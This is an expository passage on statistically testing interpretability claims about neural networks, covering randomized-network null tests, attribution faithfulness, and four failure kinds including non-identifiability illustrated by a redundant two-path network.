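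The choice of null also affects which claim is tested. In an experiment on the locations of places, the researchers kept the trained word embeddings and randomized only the layers above them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude, and the randomized layers reduced this to about 38%. The final layers of the trained network did significantly better than the randomized ones. Randomizing the embeddings as well would have tested a different claim, because it would also have removed the information they gained in training.

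For feature attributions, the paper suggests setting T to the correlation between the attributions and the measured effects of interventions. This is a poor choice for testing faithfulness. In a linear model, the contributions predict the effect of every deletion exactly, whatever the weights are. T is therefore 1 for the trained model and for every random one, so the p-value is also 1 and the attributions fail the test even though they are correct.

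The test is more useful for claims about what a network has learned. For example, T could be the share of the attribution that falls on the dog in a photograph. If that share is just as large for random networks, the heatmap is no evidence that training made the network focus on dogs. The earlier model-randomization test instead checks whether an individual map changes when the weights do.

### Failures that an interval can and cannot detect

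*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four kinds of failure. The small models used so far provide an example of each:

| Failure | Example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error: the result varies with the sample or random seed | Ten random orders rank one feature of min(x₁, x₂) above the other at (1, 3), although their Shapley values are equal | an interval over repeated draws |
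| Misspecification: even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits badly | No vector predicts every deletion for x₁ OR x₂ | the error that remains in the best fit |
| Non-identifiability: incompatible explanations fit equally well | Two thermometers always agree, so the data cannot show which one matters | a search for other explanations with the same fit |
| Mismatch: the measured quantity is not the one in the claim | An analyst reports the gradient (1, 3) as each feature's share of the score | a definition of the target quantity |

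A standard confidence interval accounts only for estimation error, and only for variation from the steps that the analyst chose to repeat. In the other three cases, more data can make the interval arbitrarily narrow without fixing the problem. Two intervals can also fail to overlap solely because of one of these problems, as they would for the gradient and the contribution of x₂ in a linear model.

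The paper describes non-identifiability as the most serious of the four, and illustrates it with a network that has two redundant paths. The network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, into two internal units, A and B, and outputs A OR B. One proposed explanation includes only A, another only B, and a third both. All three predict the output correctly for every input, so repeating the test on new inputs cannot distinguish them. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either, because A alone and B alone are equally simple.

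A researcher can instead distinguish the explanations by setting one unit at a time. If A is set to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, but the explanation that includes only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the explanation that includes only A in the same way. Only the explanation with both units predicts the result of every such intervention.
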